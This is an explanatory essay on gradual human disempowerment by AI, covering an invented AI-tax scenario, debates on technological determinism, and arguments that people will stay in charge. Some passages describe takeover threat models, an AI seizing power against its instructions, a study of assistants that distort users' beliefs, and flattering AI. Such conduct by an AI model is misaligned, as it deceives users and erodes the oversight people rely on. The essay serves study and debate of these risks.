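The scenario begins with a budget shortfall. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that workers pay income and payroll taxes, while existing law doesn't treat AI systems as taxable persons. When AI replaces workers, the government therefore loses revenue just as more people need support. In this scenario, the government sensibly taxes AI companies and uses the money to pay everyone a monthly allowance. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) lists several real American proposals of this kind, including a 10% surcharge on AI usage fees from Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo and a 3% levy on revenue from AI use that Amodei has suggested.

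The allowance keeps people fed, but the government now depends on them much less. Before, a strike by half the workforce cost the treasury 27.5% of its revenue in lost wage taxes alone while it lasted. Now it costs 5%. Even the taxes on purchases come largely from money the government has just handed out.

Education also stops paying for itself. Suppose the government used to spend 10,000 crowns training an accountant, and the training raised the accountant's annual pay by 3,000 crowns. At a tax rate of 40%, the treasury got back 1,200 crowns a year and recovered its money in just over eight years. When AI keeps the accounts for almost nothing, the training raises nobody's pay and the treasury gets nothing back. But a new power line for a data centre brings in revenue within a year or two.

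If the three companies pay equal amounts, the departure of one would cost the country a fifth of its revenue. So when one company asks for an exemption from the rule that an official must review every refused allowance, the finance ministry agrees. The ministry also lets AI draft the budget, because the AI forecasts better than the ministry's economists, and those who retire aren't replaced. Some years later, a party wins an election by promising to raise the allowance by half. By then, nobody at the ministry can write a budget without the companies' systems. The systems correctly forecast that the companies would leave if taxes went up, and the new minister drops the promise.

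Nobody rigged the election, and no AI disobeyed anyone. Each decision looked right to the people who made it. The treasury closed a budget gap, the ministry chose the more accurate forecast, and the voters kept an allowance that arrived on time. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* makes the same point about companies and politicians who adopt AI early. Their success encourages competitors to follow, and the loss of control shows up only later.

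In a sudden seizure of power, by contrast, an AI system acts against its instructions, and people can at least try to catch it and switch it off. Tests for deceptive AI might prevent such a seizure, but they would find nothing wrong in the invented country, where switching off the AI would also stop the allowance. The slow process could still lead to a sudden takeover. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is one where gradual disempowerment gets part of the way before a faster takeover happens.

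Oil states are the nearest real comparison to a state living on AI revenue. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by the amount of text it processes, makes this comparison with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Saudi Arabia's actual record supports the argument better, because the government has given its citizens jobs and cheap services but has never let them elect a national legislature. Norway also exports a lot of oil and has stayed thoroughly democratic, but it was a democracy with strong trade unions before it found oil, and it still taxes wages heavily. This suggests that having strong institutions in place before the money arrives helps.

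### Would loyal AI, property and votes be enough?

Alignment means getting AI systems to reliably pursue the aims people give them. Davidson argues that if developers solved it, the leaders of governments and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were about to lose control, and that there would be few enough of these leaders to agree to stop it. Davidson also objects to treating every handover to AI as a loss, since people might get more of what they want from better decision-makers. Chin and colleagues similarly allow that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI.

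Kulveit replies that companies and governments will build the most capable AI and their interests will shape what it is loyal to, so it will probably not be a faithful representative of any one person. If a patient's AI argued with an insurer's AI over the cost of an operation, both could be perfectly loyal, but the insurer's AI could refuse to pay, while the patient's could only complain. A loyal AI can be a good advocate, but it is of limited use to someone with nothing to bargain with.

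This answers Davidson about ordinary people, but hardly about presidents and chief executives. Duvenaud offers the example of kings, who once held absolute power and became figureheads, but kings seldom drifted out of power. The English, for instance, beheaded Charles I and drove out James II. The English aristocracy is a better example. Its members owned the land, had the political connections and could see the Industrial Revolution happening, but Duvenaud says they mostly failed to share in the new wealth.

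Davidson finds the argument much more convincing when it predicts that most people will lose power while a small elite keeps it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that all of humanity losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. If a small elite kept power, most of humanity would have lost control, but AI would not have completely replaced human control.

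People would also keep their property. Davidson points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and that people could tax any wages AI did earn. But many people own very little capital, and owners depend on a state to enforce their claims. Duvenaud calls this one of the "fuzzier parts" of the argument and admits that people might keep collecting a small rent forever.

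According to *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, people will also keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, so the remedies for some kinds of disempowerment will be political. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how formal authority could outlast real influence, as it does for the minister in the example. Its test for permanent disempowerment is stricter and requires that people have lost every realistic way to regain their influence. The invented country doesn't clearly meet this test, because it could spend ten years training economists and building a public AI system.

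In Alaska, voters have only partly been able to protect an income that comes from the state. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 the governor, facing a budget gap, cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court allowed it. Alaskans then elected a governor who promised full payments, but they have mostly received less than the old formula would give them.

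### Probabilities, models and measurements

Kulveit and colleagues describe mechanisms but don't estimate how likely these are to lead to disaster. Davidson finds the discussion too abstract to show how strong the pressures are, and would like concrete cases in which institutions have strong reasons to harm people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that the scenario assumes uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress were interrupted, AI might only partly replace workers, who would then keep some bargaining power.

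Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%, but this personal estimate covers every route to disaster, including a sudden takeover. It also depends heavily on values, and Duvenaud would lower it to 5% or 10% if a future of competing digital beings counted as good. 80,000 Hours says the likelihood of the various scenarios is very uncertain.

Some researchers have begun to make the idea more precise. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person who takes advice from an AI. Simplified, its index is:

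disempowerment = what the person could achieve alone − what the person can expect to achieve with the adviser

Both quantities are measured against the person's original goals. If on her own she could get 70 points' worth of what she wanted, and she expects 60 with the adviser, the index is 10. A helpful adviser lowers the index. In the model, the adviser's growing influence can also reduce what she could get by ignoring the advice, even though her goals stay the same. The model doesn't cover institutions. It also leaves out changes in people's goals, which are central to the argument about culture.

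In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Two of them also co-wrote the original paper. They used software to flag conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values. They didn't count merely losing a skill, so someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars is not disempowered by their definition.

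The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, sent them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Among conversations that users rated, moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't say why, and the mix of people giving ratings may have changed.

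Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. That fits a scenario Davidson describes in the paper's defence, in which companies sell flattering AI because customers prefer it, and customers gradually stop wanting to hear the truth. But the study measured individuals, and the main claim is about institutions. A direct test would repeat Gilens and Page's comparison of policy with public opinion as governments come to rely less on wages.

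Figures on how widely people use AI can't settle whether people are losing control. Programmers who let AI write all their code may have gained power by it, as *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out. A better sign is whether people approve AI decisions without really checking them, which an examiner can test by slipping in decisions that people ought to reject. Duvenaud told Wiblin that a co-author, Deger Turan, was helping to develop a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud is also helping to train a language model only on text from before 1930, to see how well it predicts later headlines. If the method works on the past, researchers could use it to forecast how institutions will change.

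### What the authors think would prevent it

Kulveit and colleagues think that people can still intervene. Their proposals include:

- measuring how much influence people and AI systems have, and watching for warning signs
- requiring human oversight of important decisions, and taxing AI revenue progressively
- strengthening democratic processes, and building AI delegates that represent people's interests and can still compete
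- research into keeping whole societies, and not just single AI systems, in line with human values.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls on researchers to find the thresholds beyond which people's influence is badly compromised. Without knowing them, a government can't tell how much delegation is safe.

The invented country shows a weakness in the tax proposal. Taxing AI companies gives people an income, but it doesn't make anyone need those people, and it leaves the treasury relying on the companies for revenue. The tax would protect people better if the law also gave them something the government couldn't easily take back, such as company shares held in their own names.

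Davidson would leave most of this work until later, because a slow process gives people time to understand it and better AI to help them respond. Duvenaud wants better forecasting, coordination and government before people lose the power to insist on them. Waiting makes sense for remedies that will still be available later, such as a change in the tax rate, but not for keeping the ministry's economists. Keeping them would have cost only a few salaries, and after they retired the country needed years to train others.

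## The case that nothing can stop it

Kulveit and colleagues offer remedies because they think people can still change course. Technological determinists doubt that. They think the invented country could have kept its economists and still reached the same outcome a few years later.

The boldest recent version comes from Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley". People can put barriers in the way, by banning one technology or pushing another, but the water reaches the valley floor all the same. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

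1. Each invention depends on earlier ones, so technologies can appear only in a certain order.
2. Once the earlier ones exist, somebody soon makes the next, and it hardly matters who.
3. People can give up a technology that has a good substitute, but not one that offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages.
4. AI that does whole jobs would offer such advantages, because a machine could in principle perform any task.
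5. Somebody will therefore build it, and any country that declines to use it will fall far behind.

For the second step they rely on inventions that several people made at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly first ran a jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain followed in April. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day, 14 February 1876. Kevin Kelly, in *Progression of the Inevitable*, adds that Antonio Meucci had a telephone of sorts more than a decade earlier but was too poor to keep up his claim. Once the supporting technology exists, Kelly writes, the next step emerges "as if on cue". Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. By their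 estimate, enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

Whole societies seem to converge as well. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated fields, cities on a grid, currency, tax officials and a hereditary nobility.

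The third step deals with the objection that people have sometimes refused a technology. Americans nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, but they could burn coal and gas instead. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. The American government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within about five years. Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but they argue that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone much of an advantage, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence.

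They illustrate the fourth step with cleaning. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, while a factory can make a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They therefore expect full automation to eventually replace tools that only assist people.

All of this is about who does the work. The owners of a fully automated economy could in principle still direct it, so a further argument, such as the one about gradual disempowerment, is needed to show that automation would lead to a loss of control.

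### Why competition might leave no choice

Economists had asked much earlier whether technology follows a fixed path. In *Do Machines Make History?*, Heilbroner (1967) argued that the steam mill had to come after the hand mill. Hero of Alexandria described a steam engine in antiquity, but only as an expensive toy. To build a useful one, James Watt needed workshops that could cast a large iron cylinder accurately enough to fit a piston, and those workshops depended on other industries and accumulated capital.

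Heilbroner was much more cautious about what machines do to a society, and recommended what the philosopher William James called "soft determinism". He was sure the computer would bring technicians and bureaucrats, but couldn't say whether they would work for a capitalist or a commissar. So even if inventions come in a fixed order, that doesn't settle who will be in charge, which is the question here.

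In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed a longer-term version of this argument, which he called the "technological completion conjecture". If scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, he conjectured, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The research priorities of any one decade would then change only the order in which capabilities arrived. But the conjecture depends on development continuing, and Bostrom adds that having a capability does not imply using it. For example, people could know how to build an AI that can govern a country but never let one do so.

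To argue that AI will replace human control, and not just that it can, determinists need a mechanism that compels people to adopt it. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe suggested one, which he called military-economic adaptationism. Societies may decide for themselves whether to adopt a technology, but those that adopt a useful one grow richer or stronger. The others copy them, fall behind or lose a war. Eventually, nearly every remaining society has adopted the technology, even if none of them wanted the result.

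Japan's history with guns shows that a country can hold back a technology while no stronger rival threatens it, and that such a threat can force the country to catch up. Japan's rulers shut out most foreigners in the 1630s, and for two centuries its gunsmiths made few guns and hardly improved them. American warships arrived in 1853, and within 25 years Japan had a conscript army with modern rifles.

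AI could shorten the time a country has to decide whether to adopt it. Suppose two economies start out equal, and one grows by 2% a year without AI while the other grows by 10% with it. After five years the second is about 1.5 times as large, which a cautious government might tolerate. After twenty years it is 4.5 times as large and can outspend the first on everything, including weapons. People in the slower country are still better off than when they started, so whether they must adopt AI too depends on what the faster country does with its wealth.

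Competition also rewards only AI that helps its owner win. A general gains nothing from drones that choose their own wars, nor does a bank from software that gives its money away. Dafoe's mechanism is therefore a good reason to expect powerful AI but a weaker one to expect AI that nobody controls. It does give owners a reason to loosen control where checking takes time, as with the engineering firm that becomes twelve times as fast by dropping its human review.

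### Those who welcome it, despair of it or build it anyway

People who think the change is coming regardless draw very different conclusions from it. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), is glad. Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession to AI is inevitable, for four reasons:

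- No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
- Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton's conclusion allows the successors to be "AI-enabled, augmented humans" as well as AIs. His first reason is weaker than it looks, because people who disagree about nearly everything can still agree on one rule, as countries with hostile governments agree on how aircraft should identify themselves. His fourth reason repeats the argument from inferiority, and it also fails to show that being better at decisions gives AI the authority to make them.

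In the talk abstract *The future of AI*, Sutton calls AI the next big step in the development of the universe and says we should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has also proposed that people should not resist the rise of AI. But this advice doesn't follow from inevitability, because resistance could harm the universe's development only if it could change the outcome, in which case succession isn't inevitable. Patel, who accepted all four reasons, replied that a Russian in the 1900s might well have thought the country needed change, but would still have wanted to know what the change would be before supporting it.

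Despair is also common, though few people who despair think that nothing could make a difference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than twenty years, wrote in 2022 that humanity would not solve AI alignment and should aim to "die with dignity". He measured dignity by how much an action improved the odds of survival, which assumes that actions can improve them. He has since campaigned for an international ban.

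Others build AI because they expect somebody to build it anyway. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, wrote to Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They launched OpenAI that December. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems, told The New York Times in 2023 that he consoled himself with the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

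Barnett and colleagues are building the technology themselves, and they end their piece by advertising for software engineers. They welcome full automation because they expect it to bring cures that greatly lengthen lives and perhaps an end to chronic pain.

### What simultaneous invention can show

Hall and Héroult independently invented the same process for making aluminium in 1886, which is good evidence that the metal would have become cheap at about the same time without Hall. But both men lived in industrial countries with generators, patent offices and buyers who wanted a light metal. If those buyers had refused to pay, both men would have failed. Simultaneous invention shows that one inventor can't hold back something many people want, but it is little help in predicting what happens when the people who pay for it stop wanting it.

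The sample is also lopsided, because inventions that nobody made leave no rival patents to count. Luke Drago objects in *Technocalvinism* that Mechanize's position can't be refuted. On that position, a technology that arrived early can't have offered a decisive advantage, and neither can one that people could have developed but didn't. The title likens the view to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who is saved before they are born. A fair test would list the decisive technologies in advance and then count those that people chose not to build. Nuclear weapons, the example Barnett and colleagues choose, would give a mixed result. Several countries built them, but only nine have them now, and Sweden and Switzerland dropped their plans.

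Barnett and colleagues also suggest that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. Heilbroner quotes a count by the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan that is evidence against this. Gilfillan found 21 basically different means of flying, four ways to make uranium explode and 20 or 30 methods of birth control. Heilbroner took this as a sign that inventions arrive in clusters when their time has come, and he may well be right. But it also means that people who wanted to fly had a choice of methods, even though aeroplanes ended up carrying nearly all the passengers.

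### Societies that went another way

The Aztecs put wheels on toys but had no carts. Drago doubts the explanation historians often give, that they lacked animals to pull them, because people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto their backs. Europeans adopted the wheelbarrow roughly a thousand years after the Chinese, even though they already had all the parts. Drago's other cases include Roman concrete, whose recipe was lost for nearly two millennia, and a Greek geared device for tracking the heavens, which nobody matched in complexity until at least the fourteenth century.

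Barnett and colleagues' comparison with Spain leaves out that the Aztecs lacked steel swords, guns and ocean-going ships. Cortés took their capital within two years, helped by smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies. The conquest supports Dafoe's mechanism better than it supports convergence, because the two societies had taken different paths for thousands of years and the resulting differences led to the Aztecs' defeat when they met.

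A determinist could reply that such cases don't count, because these were not properly technological societies. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, examines this reply in *No True Scotland*. If a civilisation is defined by its roads, writing and monuments, it is circular to say that all civilisations converged on them. The definition also leaves out places such as Cahokia, in what is now Illinois, which had a complex hierarchy but no writing. The surviving evidence is biased too. In the second century the Kushan empire built wooden towers near modern Peshawar that dwarfed almost anything in Rome, but lightning burned them down and left almost nothing to study.

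Maas thinks the best version of the reply is that only the technologies that led to the industrial revolution matter. But historians disagree about which technologies those were. Mining mattered most if the key was cheap coal, and the printing press did if it was the exchange of ideas. Maas would count both divergent and convergent cases, wherever they come from.

That seems to refute anyone who claims a law of history. It is less clear whether the Aztec example applies to AI companies, which compete for the same customers and read one another's papers within hours. The Aztecs' lack of wheeled carts would not have troubled Heilbroner, because he thought determinism was a problem of one period, in which markets drive technical change and "the agencies for the control or guidance of technology are still rudimentary". If he was right, the pressure is real now and would ease as those agencies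 grew stronger.

Cases from that period are more useful. French and then English manufacturers tried making machines from interchangeable parts, but the system did not spread, for lack of government interest or buyers. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. Drago points to renewable energy, which governments and investors funded before it could compete with fossil fuels, as it now can. Barnett and colleagues treat energy as an easy case because it has substitutes, but people had to create this substitute deliberately. Maas has also collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, restrained or abandoned, though many still need proper study.

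### Eventually is not the same as soon

Fernando Borretti, in *On Inevitability* (2026), thinks the word "inevitable" is misleading because it sets no time limit. Over a million years almost anything will happen, including human extinction. Arguing that we might as well build machines that surpass people now, because they will exist one day, is like arguing that we might as well die today because we will die eventually. Borretti suggests adding a number of years to the word, so that "10-inevitable" would mean that nothing can prevent something from happening within ten years.

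Once the claim includes a number, it needs evidence about the next ten years, which the valley floor analogy doesn't provide. Borretti's evidence is that frontier AI is extremely concentrated. He counts two leading companies in one city, spending hundreds of billions of dollars, and a small set of researchers who move between them. Only the United States and China are in the race. He asks how something so centralised can be inevitable.

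The count of two is too low, since Google also builds frontier models. The general point holds today but may not for long. Suppose training a certain dangerous model costs $10 billion this year, and better methods and chips cut the cost by two-thirds annually. After five years it costs about $41 million, which thousands of companies could afford. A ban that at first had to bind only a few companies would then have to bind far more. So concentration makes a delay feasible but not permanent, and a government would need to put the extra time to use.

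Dafoe argues that determinists and their critics disagree because they are looking at different scales. Over centuries and continents, competition produces trends that no minister or inventor could have reversed, but within one factory or one law, people argue and choose, and things could have gone otherwise. Bostrom similarly suggests that the distant future can be easier to predict than the near future, just as we may know where a traveller will be five hours into her journey without knowing where she will be after one.

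Whether people keep control of AI depends largely on details that are small on Dafoe's scale. It may depend on whether a company tests a model before releasing it, or whether a ministry keeps staff who can write a budget. A historian writing in 2500 might see the same steady rise in automation either way.

*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize, makes the point from the determinist side. It holds that the way people produce things shapes their societies, and accepts that much of the British empire was bound to become independent. But the colonies became independent in very different ways. America fought a war and Canada left slowly and peacefully, while independence in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. The reply also argues that some things resist such pressures for a long time. Some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years instead of running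 down to the sea, and the Amish still farm in Pennsylvania.

Chance may matter more than any of these cases suggests. In another reply to Mechanize, summarised in *human agency at stake*, Ilija Lichkovski argues that history follows a power law, meaning that a few events account for most of the effect, much as a few earthquakes do most of the damage. If so, a determinist could be right about nearly every year but wrong about the few that matter most.

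None of this shows that delay is good. *Water Above the Ocean* also raises the concern that people will die waiting for self-driving cars and new medicines. But that is a reason to choose speed, so it assumes that we have a choice, which the claim that nothing can stop AI denies.

### The idle argument

Greek philosophers knew a short proof that effort is useless, and called it the idle argument because anyone who believed it would do nothing. Cicero reports it in *On Fate*, from the first century BC:

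1. If you are fated to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you won't recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. So calling a doctor is pointless.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed that fate governs everything, but he denied that this makes action pointless. He argued that some outcomes are fated together with the acts that bring them about. It may be fated that Laius will have a son, Oedipus, but not "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman". In the same way, a patient may be fated to recover by calling a doctor.

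The mistake is in the words "whether or not". Suppose 90 of every 100 patients with some infection recover if they see a doctor, and 40 if they don't. Anna sees a doctor and recovers. She may have been fated to recover, but it doesn't follow that she would have recovered without the doctor. Even in a world ruled by fate, seeing a doctor makes the difference for about half of these patients.

Chrysippus's reply separates determinism from fatalism, which people often confuse. A determinist thinks that earlier causes, including human decisions, settle everything, while a fatalist thinks the outcome will be the same whatever anyone decides. A thorough determinist about AI can still think a treaty would work, if the causes that lead people to sign one are in place.

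Barnett and colleagues move from one view to the other when they write that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "regardless of what choices we make now". Their argument is better than the idle argument, though, because it gives a reason, which is that if some people refuse to build AI, others will build it. That is a claim about what other people would do, so evidence can count for or against it.

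Drago thinks Mechanize's behaviour undercuts its claim that the outcome is inevitable. The company is recruiting engineers to bring it about, much as Marx called the workers' revolution a law of history and wrote a famous pamphlet to promote it. This criticism is a little unfair, because Barnett and colleagues say openly that they want to hasten the outcome, and it is consistent to believe that something will certainly happen and to work to make it happen sooner. But their position does concede that people's choices affect the timing, and those who want to slow AI down are mostly asking for a say in that.

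### "If I don't, someone else will"

This is the form in which the argument reaches people who actually have a decision to make, such as an engineer with a job offer. It is sometimes true. For it to hold, several things have to be the case:

- Somebody else has the skill, money and chips to do the work.
- They want to do it, and their decision doesn't depend on yours.
- They would do it about as soon.
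- What they made would have about the same effects.

An ordinary programmer at a large AI company probably meets these conditions fairly well, since hundreds of others applied for the job, but a researcher with rare skills doesn't. Drago mentions one who turned down a reported billion dollars from Meta, which wouldn't have offered that much to someone it could easily replace.

When a whole company stops, the argument that "someone else will" build it tends to be right about the outcome but wrong about the timing, because it ignores how long the delay would be. Suppose a leading company stops and its nearest rival is six months behind. If the rival carries on as before, the world gains six months. The rival might also relax once nobody is ahead of it. If there is a one-in-five chance that it then takes two years, the expected delay is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 24, or 9.6 months. The delay could also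 be shorter, if the rival hires the first company's staff and gets there in four months.

OpenAI's history is a fair test of the second condition. Altman wanted an alternative to Google because he thought AI was coming anyway. OpenAI built ChatGPT on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers had invented and published. Google then hurried out its own chatbot, and former OpenAI staff had already left to found Anthropic. So OpenAI, started because others would build AI anyway, helped create some of those competitors. Drago thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer, but that is hard to check. Google already had a working chatbot internally, so something like ChatGPT would probably have appeared within a few years.

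The argument also fails when every company uses it. Five companies can each say truthfully that the other four would continue without them, but this doesn't show that the five couldn't stop together. Each company's excuse is true only because the others rely on the same one. Whether rivals can hold one another to a joint promise to stop is a separate problem.

Another question is who is responsible. In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the example of George, a chemist with small children and no job. George is offered work on chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm. If only the results count, George should take it. Williams thought this ignored the important fact that any weapons George made would be his own doing. Most people would agree that a hired killer can't excuse a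 murder by pointing out that the client had someone else ready to do it.

George's case is still the strongest one for taking the job, because he would do less harm in it than his replacement. Safety-minded AI companies make a similar argument about themselves. It holds only if they behave differently from the competitor they displace and don't speed up the whole field. How a company acts when caution costs it money is partial evidence on both conditions.

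### Whether believing it makes people give in

Psychologists have found that people often persuade themselves to like what they expect to get. Just before the 2000 American presidential election, Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost surveyed 288 people and varied how likely it appeared that George W. Bush or Al Gore would win. Both Democrats and Republicans judged a candidate's victory more desirable when it seemed more likely. People who didn't care much about the election showed no such effect.

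In 2018 Kristin Laurin tested whether people's attitudes shift when an expected change takes effect, comparing their answers in the days just before and just after. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably once it was in force. After Ontario banned smoking in places such as restaurant patios, smokers remembered having smoked there less than people had reported before the ban. Americans' attitudes to Donald Trump improved after his first inauguration. All of them had already known the change was coming, so learning about it can't explain the shift.

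People's reactions seem to depend on whether they think the outcome is certain. In an earlier experiment, Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told some people that a lower speed limit was definitely coming, and others that it was very likely but still needed a vote. Compared with people who had heard nothing about its chances, the first group viewed the limit more favourably and the second group less favourably. Telling people that AI is almost certain to take over may therefore strengthen their opposition, which would soften only once they thought the takeover was certain.

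People can give up on preventing an outcome without liking it. Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes tested this kind of giving up in 2020, with a game in which voting cost participants money. Fewer of them voted when forecasts made the result look more certain. Even an accurate forecast can have this effect if it is lopsided, and it can turn out wrong if enough people don't vote as a result.

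Unlike the elections, bans and speed limits in these studies, AI has no single start date. It spreads gradually, through individual offices and phone updates, so people may adjust to each step without ever considering the whole change. Dotson (2015) argued, on theoretical grounds, that daily constraints help produce the belief that some technologies are unavoidable. A driver who can pay for parking only by smartphone, for example, has a practical reason to believe that smartphones are unavoidable. An experiment on AI would need to vary how settled its spread appears while keeping its benefits and dangers the same, and then measure what people do, such as whether they sign a petition or turn down a job.

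Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton on how often inventors duplicate one another's work. Merton also coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. His example was a solvent bank that fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money.

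## The case that people will stay in charge

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They expect it to keep improving, perhaps indefinitely, but deny that it must therefore end up in control. They reject technological determinism because, they argue, AI changes society only when people use it, and people can decide where to use it and what it may do. They call AI "normal" to describe it today, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how people should treat it.

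### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the climate because they have better tools and more knowledge. AI is another such tool, so the fair comparison is between AI alone and people who use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI alone to have a large advantage in few tasks. Chess is one, because fast calculation decides the game. Running a nuclear reactor also takes superhuman speed, but engineers leave the fast parts to narrow automatic tools and keep control of the plant.

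Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep very capable AI from becoming powerful, whereas many safety researchers assume it will become powerful and try to make sure it uses its power well. Narayanan and Kapoor borrow methods from older kinds of engineering, such as circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a limit, and "least privilege", which means giving software access only to what its task requires. For example, an agent that books business trips needs a calendar and a card with a spending limit, but not the password to the company's bank account.

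They don't want a person to approve every action. That person would either approve actions without properly checking them or lose out to a less careful competitor, as with the engineering firm's ten-hour review. Their case therefore depends on whether looser forms of oversight work on fast and capable systems.

### The speed of institutions

A company can release a new AI model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but people take much longer to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

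Electricity spread slowly too, and it hardly showed in the productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they rearranged whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Progress is also slower where AI's mistakes can hurt people. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it had partly been predicting what doctors already knew. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also learned from experience, but they needed more than two decades because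 developers couldn't let them crash repeatedly in order to learn.

Competition could still push companies to cut corners. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that caution won among self-driving car companies, where Waymo leads the field, while Cruise lost its licence and closed, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media went differently, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. The invented country's welfare system would be more like social media, because its errors would be harder to see than a car crash. A family wrongly refused its allowance may never learn that a program made the mistake.

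### Directing AI as a job

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of telling AI systems what to do, watching them and stepping in. Something similar happened in factories, where people now run machines that do what workers once did by hand. People who commission software already put a lot of effort into specifying what it should do.

The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sees no reason why AI couldn't also manage other AIs. Companies could pay managers for permission to record their work, then train the next model on the recordings. Another critic points out in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* that in Narayanan's own picture of the future, AI takes over most of the decisions of Tim Cook, Apple's longtime head. The critic asks what is left for human brains to do if AI does the thinking.

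Narayanan has answered that people will do the work that falls between tasks, which is essential but hard to write down as an instruction. This makes people a bottleneck, which he thinks is good because they need such bottlenecks to stay in control.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to keep people involved, since poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. This argument is convincing as long as human direction improves results. If AI managers came to make fewer mistakes than human ones, the same market forces would push people out. People could still keep the authority to decide, as patients do with surgeons, but they would need a law or a strong custom to protect it.

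### What human power rests on

Katja Grace of AI Impacts doubts the argument from inferiority's assumption that the cleverer party ends up in charge. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius, and Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from other people's accumulated discoveries and from a society that lets him trade, bank and send messages.

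An AI system somewhat cleverer than any person would also need a place in society to get much done. Grace points out that it might have no property, vote or wages, and that the money it earned would go to its owner. It also couldn't match what large groups of people do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with someone as brilliant as John von Neumann working on it.

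Among people, intelligence brings only a modest advantage. Grace cites very rough estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. People's abilities vary a lot at some tasks, which weakens the objection that people are too alike for this to tell us much about AI. Chess programs, for example, reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997.

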